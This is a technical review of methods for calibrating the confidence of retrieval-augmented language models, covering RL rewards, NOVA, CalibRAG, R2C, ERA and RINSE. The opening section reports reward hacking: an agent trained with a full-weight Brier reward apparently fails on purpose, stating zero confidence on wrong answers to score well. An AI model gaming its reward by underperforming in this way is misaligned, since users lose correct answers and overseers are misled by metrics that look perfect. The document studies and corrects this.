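Training can change the ranking as well as the level of confidence. Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent searches a copy of Wikipedia, answers and states a confidence q, and a program then computes a reward. If the reward depends only on the answer, the agent loses nothing by always claiming certainty. The Brier reward therefore subtracts the squared error of the confidence, multiplied by a weight λ:

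- correct answer: 1 − λ(1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −λq²

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is:

p − λ[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the expected reward for a given probability p of being correct is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. But the agent can also change p by choosing a different answer. If it gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, it earns a reward of exactly 0.

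At full weight (λ = 1), the expected reward for a real attempt is p² − (q − p)², which is positive only if q is less than 2p. An agent that has a 35% chance of being right (p = 0.35) but states a confidence of 0.95 (q = 0.95) can expect −0.24, so it does better by failing on purpose and admitting it. If it stated 0.35, it could expect 0.12. The agent must therefore learn to state its confidence accurately before hard questions are worth attempting.

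The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter agent on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, which it had not seen in training. The constant forecast always equals the average accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.587 | 0.227 | 0.702 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 34.8% | 0.583 | 0.549 | 0.227 | 0.702 |
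| Brier reward, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.167 | 0.983 |
| Brier reward, λ = 1/3 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.230 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated reward | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.191 | 0.232 | 0.763 |

With full weight, all three measures became almost perfect while the agent lost more than a third of its correct answers. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent earned reward without doing the intended task.

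The agent appears to have done so by giving each answer a confidence of either 0 or 1. Suppose it gave 212 correct answers and 27 wrong ones with a confidence of 1, and 761 wrong answers with a confidence of 0. ECE and the Brier score would both be 27/1,000, or 0.027, and AUROC would be 1 − ½ × 27/788, or 0.983. These match the published figures, and the same calculation reproduces the agent's AUROC on the other two sets of questions. The high AUROC therefore comes largely from wrong answers to which the agent gave a confidence of 0.

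Such an agent may still be useful if software treats zero confidence as abstention. By this reconstruction, it would answer 239 questions and get 89% of them right. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1, it would score 185, while the original agent would score −304 if it answered everything. But a user who wanted as many correct answers as possible would be better off with the original agent.

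The margin-separated reward is meant to remove the incentive to fail:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

A correct answer now earns at least 1, even with zero confidence, and a wrong one earns at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the new reward is (1 + β) times the Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β), so a β of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1/3. If β₁ and β₂ differ, stating the true probability no longer maximises the expected reward. For example, with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, an agent with an even chance of being right would do best to state 0.33.

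In practice, the margin-separated reward improved ECE, the Brier score and AUROC for all three agents without a large loss of accuracy:

| Agent and questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast after training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 43.1% → 45.5% | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.519 → 0.303 | 0.248 | 0.600 → 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 61.1% → 69.3% | 0.363 → 0.238 | 0.367 → 0.255 | 0.213 | 0.563 → 0.637 |
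| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 45.7% → 45.5% | 0.452 → 0.272 | 0.438 → 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.634 → 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA Verified | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.398 → 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA Verified | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.210 → 0.106 | 0.243 | 0.874 → 0.929 |

These gains are real, but calibration was very poor to begin with. After training, all three agents beat a constant forecast's Brier score on SimpleQA Verified but still did worse than it on Natural Questions. ECE and the Brier score are nearly equal in several rows, which suggests the agents still stated confidences close to 0 or 1 most of the time.

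### Training on noisy passages

Liu and colleagues trained models on examples of bad evidence instead. Their method, NOVA, has three rules:

- If passages conflict, the model should answer from its parametric knowledge, with the confidence it would have had without passages.
- If some passages are irrelevant, it should respond as if they weren't there.
- If no passage helps, it should again answer from its parametric knowledge.

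They gave each model HotpotQA questions with three passages, which either included a gold passage and at least one misleading one, included a gold passage and useless ones, or were all useless. The model judged each passage, judged the group as a whole, applied the rules, and then gave an answer and a confidence. It did this 16 times per question, and a program chose which responses to train on. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filters left the following numbers:

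| Filter | Responses left |
|---|---|
| None | 96,000 |
| The program can read the answer, confidence and judgements | 78,200 |
| The judgements of the passages are correct | 35,255 |
| The reasoning mentions the rules | 28,790 |
| Only the response with the lowest squared error for each question | 4,895 |
| Only questions that remain for all four models | 2,801 |
| Equal numbers of the three kinds of passage group | 1,945 |

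Two of these filters are questionable. The rule filter checks for words such as "rules" and "Step 4", so a response can pass without applying a rule properly. The squared-error filter scores each response's confidence after its correctness is known. If a model answers a question correctly in four of 16 attempts with a confidence of 0.9, and wrongly in the other 12 with a confidence of 0.8, the filter keeps one of the correct answers. The model then learns to state 0.9 on a question it had a 25% chance of answering correctly.

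NOVA still worked better than training on the same questions, answers and confidences without the reasoning. The table gives averages over four question sets with passages from ordinary BM25 searches.

| Model | ECE: untrained | ECE: labels only | ECE: NOVA | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: labels only | AUROC: NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.455 | 0.379 | 0.249 | 0.641 | 0.708 | 0.769 |
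| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 0.422 | 0.345 | 0.655 | 0.645 | 0.691 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.418 | 0.548 | 0.297 | 0.668 | 0.563 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.520 | 0.632 | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.534 | 0.658 |

Training on labels alone made both reasoning models worse, probably in part because it taught them to answer without their usual reasoning. NOVA lowered ECE by 0.146 on average with BM25 and by 0.191 with Contriever, compared with 0.109 on the generated passages that resembled its training data. The larger reductions on real passages suggest that NOVA learned more than how to recognize generated ones.

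The remaining errors are large, however, and Liu and colleagues report no Brier scores. On the generated passages, accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for three models but fell by about 5 points for Llama. For the two reasoning models, sampling was a strong alternative that required no training. Agreement among their sampled answers had an average ECE of 0.190 and 0.170 on the generated passages, compared with 0.311 and 0.344 for NOVA's verbal confidence, and its AUROC was about the same as NOVA's or slightly better. Sampling takes extra computation for every question, while NOVA takes it only during training.

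To find where the gain arose, Liu and colleagues also replaced the untrained model's responses with NOVA's, one kind of evidence at a time. Each replacement lowered ECE, and replacing all the responses lowered it most. This shows that NOVA helps with each kind of evidence. It doesn't show that each rule is necessary, because the model that wrote the replacements had learned all three rules.

### Should conflict send a model back to its memory?

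NOVA's conflict rule is the most disputable of the three. Liu and colleagues argue that the model can't determine which passage is true, so it should rely on what it learned in training. In their *Simpsons* example, where three passages name three different planets, NOVA reduced the stated confidence from 80% to 10%. The lower figure is a better warning to the user, but the rule as written justifies it only if the model's confidence would have been that low without passages.

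The health questions of Han and colleagues provide a rough test of the rule. Answering with no documents can be compared with answering with both the correct and the incorrect one, averaged over the two orders:

| Documents | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.665 |
| Both | 0.770 | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.704 |

Answering from memory gives better accuracy and a better Brier score here, but worse ECE and AUROC. These were yes/no questions about well-known health topics, on which the models already did well. In Setiawan's GRAB-RAG test, by contrast, the models could correctly answer from memory only 12% of the questions that had misleading versions, and their average stated confidence when they tried was 91%. Falling back on memory in that test would have replaced uncertain evidence with confident errors.

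The rule also discards the information in conflicting passages. If one page says the Olympics ended on 20 February and another says 27 February, both dates are more plausible than a third from the model's memory. A page may also contradict the model's memory because it is newer, and getting newer information is a common reason for using retrieval. A more cautious rule would use memory as one more source and lower the confidence if the conflict remained.

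### Choosing documents by their chance of success

CalibRAG tries to avoid bad evidence before the model answers. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a forecaster that reads a query and a document and predicts whether someone who relies on that document will answer correctly. The system then works in four stages:

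1. It retrieves 20 documents.
2. The forecaster scores each one, and the system selects the document with the highest score.
3. If that score is below 0.5, the system can rewrite the query and search again.
4. The model writes guidance from the selected document, and the system shows the score as the confidence.

The training labels came from simulated users. For each document, a language model wrote guidance, a model playing the user answered the question ten times, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers. The label was the fraction marked right, so seven right answers gave a label of 0.7. Training used a strictly proper scoring rule.

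The next table compares CalibRAG with two ways of reordering documents by relevance on HotpotQA.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that compares query and document | 35.0% | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.227 | 0.607 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge of relevance | 38.5% | 0.248 | 0.297 | 0.237 | 0.606 |
| CalibRAG | 42.4% | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.725 |

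CalibRAG improved accuracy and all three measures, and its Brier score beat the constant forecast. The ECE comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the other methods' confidences are relevance scores that were not designed as probabilities. With the older Llama-2-7B, CalibRAG's Brier scores were 0.287 on Natural Questions and 0.262 on WebQA, both worse than a constant forecast (0.234 and 0.241).

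A forecaster given only a query and a document has little chance of detecting a plausible falsehood. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 documents can also favour those whose scores are too high. Jang and colleagues measured calibration after this selection, so their ECE of 0.106 on HotpotQA includes any such effect.

### Detecting confident errors

Han and colleagues leave the answers alone and try to rank them better. Their conflict-aware score combines the model's confidence c with a detector's estimate r of the probability that the answer is a confident error:

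score = 0.5c − 0.5r

An answer with confidence 0.98 and r = 0.7 scores 0.14, while one with confidence 0.85 and r = 0.2 scores about 0.33, so the system ranks the less confident answer higher. The detector is a logistic regression that uses the model's confidence and a numerical summary of the question and documents. It was trained on answers labeled right or wrong, and wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 counted as confident errors.

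The table shows how much the score improved average accuracy over ranking by confidence alone.

| Target coverage | Incorrect document only | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | +7.2 points | +3.6 points |
| 50% | +20.4 points | +10.4 points |
| 25% | +33.4 points | +14.4 points |

At 25% coverage with only the incorrect document, accuracy rose from roughly 40% to 73%. The detector's AUROC in that condition was 0.718, compared with 0.478 for confidence. The detector's score isn't a probability, so ECE and the Brier score don't apply to it, and it doesn't change accuracy when the system answers every question.

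These gains probably overstate what the method would achieve in practice. Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each condition on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest in the same condition. When every document is incorrect, a detector could learn that answers agreeing with the document are usually wrong. If the documents were correct, that rule would rank wrong answers above right ones, and in deployment nobody would know in advance which condition applies.

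They also trained a detector without correctness labels, treating a drop in confidence of more than 0.3 from the correct-only prompt as a sign of risk. Its AUROC was only 0.460 with the incorrect document and 0.581 when the incorrect one came first. They changed the labels but not the condition, so this test doesn't show how well the original detector would transfer.

Ansari and Agrahari's score also uses logistic regression, but it predicts whether the passages support an answer. Its inputs are perplexity, the average and lowest token probabilities, and "semantic drift", the distance between numerical summaries of the answer and the passages. On the edited answers, it halved ECE and improved the Brier score. But its average AUROC was 0.862, against 0.867 for perplexity alone, so it improved the probabilities but not the ranking.

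On RAGTruth's ordinary answers, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.643, compared with 0.584 for perplexity. The average token probability alone reached 0.632, while drift alone was barely better than chance at 0.519. Most of the combined score's gain over perplexity therefore seems to come from averaging token probabilities differently, and little from comparing the answer with the passages.

### Varying the search

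Repeated samples from the same passages can all repeat the same error. R2C, a method for search agents by Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, changes the search as well. The agent first answers normally. The system then reruns the process ten times, each time making one of three changes:

- It rewords one of the agent's search queries.
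- It tells the agent that the material found so far was unhelpful, which prompts a new search.
- It asks the agent to check whether its final answer addresses the question and has support in the documents.

Each rerun continues to a final answer, and the confidence score is the share of these answers that match the original one. If seven of ten match, the confidence is 0.7. Each confidence score drew on about 25 different documents, compared with 16 for other methods.

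In tests of five search systems using Qwen2.5-7B, R2C had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.767 for P(True) and 0.743 for ordinary agreement among samples. R2C needed about three reruns to match the other sampling methods with ten. But Soudani and colleagues measured neither ECE nor the Brier score, so their results support using R2C to rank answers, but not treating its confidence as a probability.

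They also had the systems abstain when confidence was below 0.9. R2C made the right decision for 80.3% of questions, compared with 75.4% for the next best method. The systems' accuracies averaged about 28%, so declining every question would have been right about 72% of the time. R2C did about 8 points better than that policy, and the next best method did only about 3 points better.

R2C can help choose between systems, though it doesn't make any single system more accurate. Using R2C confidence to select among the answers of all five systems gave an average accuracy of 39.9%, compared with 33.0% for the best single system.

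### Separating memory from documents

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) adds two small classifiers to a language model. One reads the model's internal state when the prompt includes passages, and the other when the prompt has only the question. Both sort the question into one of four groups, based on whether the model has the answer in its weights and whether the passages contain it.

For each group k, a classifier gives an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. ERA turns this into a belief bₖ and leaves the rest as uncertainty u:

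bₖ = eₖ / (4 + Σe), u = 4 / (4 + Σe)

If a classifier assigns 6 units of evidence to one group and none to the others, its belief in that group is 0.6 and its uncertainty is 0.4. With no evidence, its uncertainty is 1. An ordinary classifier can't represent this, because its probabilities must add up to 1 even when it has no evidence.

ERA then combines the groups into "supported" and "unsupported" and calculates the conflict between the classifiers. If the memory classifier gives "supported" 0.6 and "unsupported" 0.1, and the passage classifier gives them 0.1 and 0.7, the conflict is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.43. During training, the model learns to prefer good responses over bad ones, such as "I don't know" over a guess when neither source has the answer. Examples with high conflict get more weight, provided the passage classifier is fairly certain.

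In ERA, "supported" means that the passages contain the correct answer, and the memory classifier has to guess whether they do without seeing them. The conflict score therefore doesn't measure disagreement about the answer itself, and two sources could give different dates without producing a high score.

The table compares ERA with DTA, an earlier method that trains models to abstain when neither source has the answer. F1 combines recall, the share of the right cases that a method finds, and precision, the share of its choices that are right.

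| Model and method | Share of answerable questions answered correctly | Answer F1 | Abstention F1 | Share of abstentions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DTA | 43.6% | 0.422 | 0.517 | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, ERA | 62.2% | 0.573 | 0.520 | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DTA | 49.0% | 0.516 | 0.533 | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ERA | 53.7% | 0.600 | 0.607 | 50.6% |

ERA improved both models' answers, but abstention F1 improved clearly only for Llama, and about half of Llama's abstentions were still unnecessary. Shin and colleagues report a lower ECE with ERA than with an ordinary classifier, but they don't report a Brier score or AUROC, so the evidence is more about abstention than calibration.

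### Checking for missing evidence before answering

Chen and colleagues argue against training the answering model to abstain. If training rewards correct answers, they reason, the model learns which questions it can answer from memory, not whether the passages are enough. Their alternative, RINSE, reads only the question and passages. It combines three scores:

- whether the passages cover every part of the question
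- whether any passage offers an answer
- whether a small language model, reading all the passages together, considers them sufficient

Across six sets of questions, RINSE scored sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence for closely matched examples 83.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier method and 78.4% for a frontier model. RINSE took 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, while models of 7 to 32 billion parameters took 150 to 855 milliseconds to write a short answer.

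Questions about invented news provide the clearest support for the argument, because no model can answer them from memory. Four methods that judge a generated answer got 50.3% to 52.0% of these pairs right, where chance is 50%, while RINSE got 77.3%.

This is an AUROC within groups of matched examples, so differences in difficulty between groups can't inflate it. But a system needs one cut-off for all its questions, and a single cut-off may not work across groups even if the examples within each group are ranked well. We also can't infer ECE or the Brier score from this result. Since RINSE checks whether the evidence is sufficient, it will probably accept a passage that is complete but false.

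### Which gains hold when the evidence changes?

The tests differ in how far they move from the conditions in which researchers developed each method:

| Method | Test on naturally retrieved passages | Test on new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Margin-separated reward | Yes, from Wikipedia | Live web search |
| NOVA | Yes, after training on generated passages | Two search methods and more passages per question |
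| CalibRAG | Yes | New search method and medical documents |
| Conflict-aware score | Real web pages, but in fixed pairs | None for the trained detector |
| Drift and uncertainty score | Yes, on RAGTruth | RAGTruth, but AUROC only |
| R2C | Yes, from Wikipedia | None, but it needs no training |
| ERA | Yes, from Wikipedia | Recent events, with some altered passages |
| RINSE | Yes | Real search results, but ranking only |

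NOVA has the most direct evidence of transfer, because its ECE and AUROC improved on real search results after it was trained on artificial ones. Xuan and colleagues report that the margin-separated reward also improved calibration with live web search, without a notable loss of accuracy. Jang and colleagues report that CalibRAG beat other trained confidence methods on medical questions, although its forecaster was trained only on general questions.

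Shin and colleagues tested ERA on recent events, using news articles as correct passages and copies with changed names or details as wrong ones. They found that ERA's answer F1 was about twice DTA's, because DTA declined too many questions. This is useful evidence about abstention on unfamiliar subjects, but it doesn't show how confident ERA was in answers copied from the altered articles.

Real search results are mostly a mixture of useful and useless passages, so a method can do well on them without handling the rarer misleading ones. None of these studies trained a method on one kind of bad evidence and then reported ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and accuracy separately for another kind. A simple way to do this would be to train only with useless passages and test with misleading ones.
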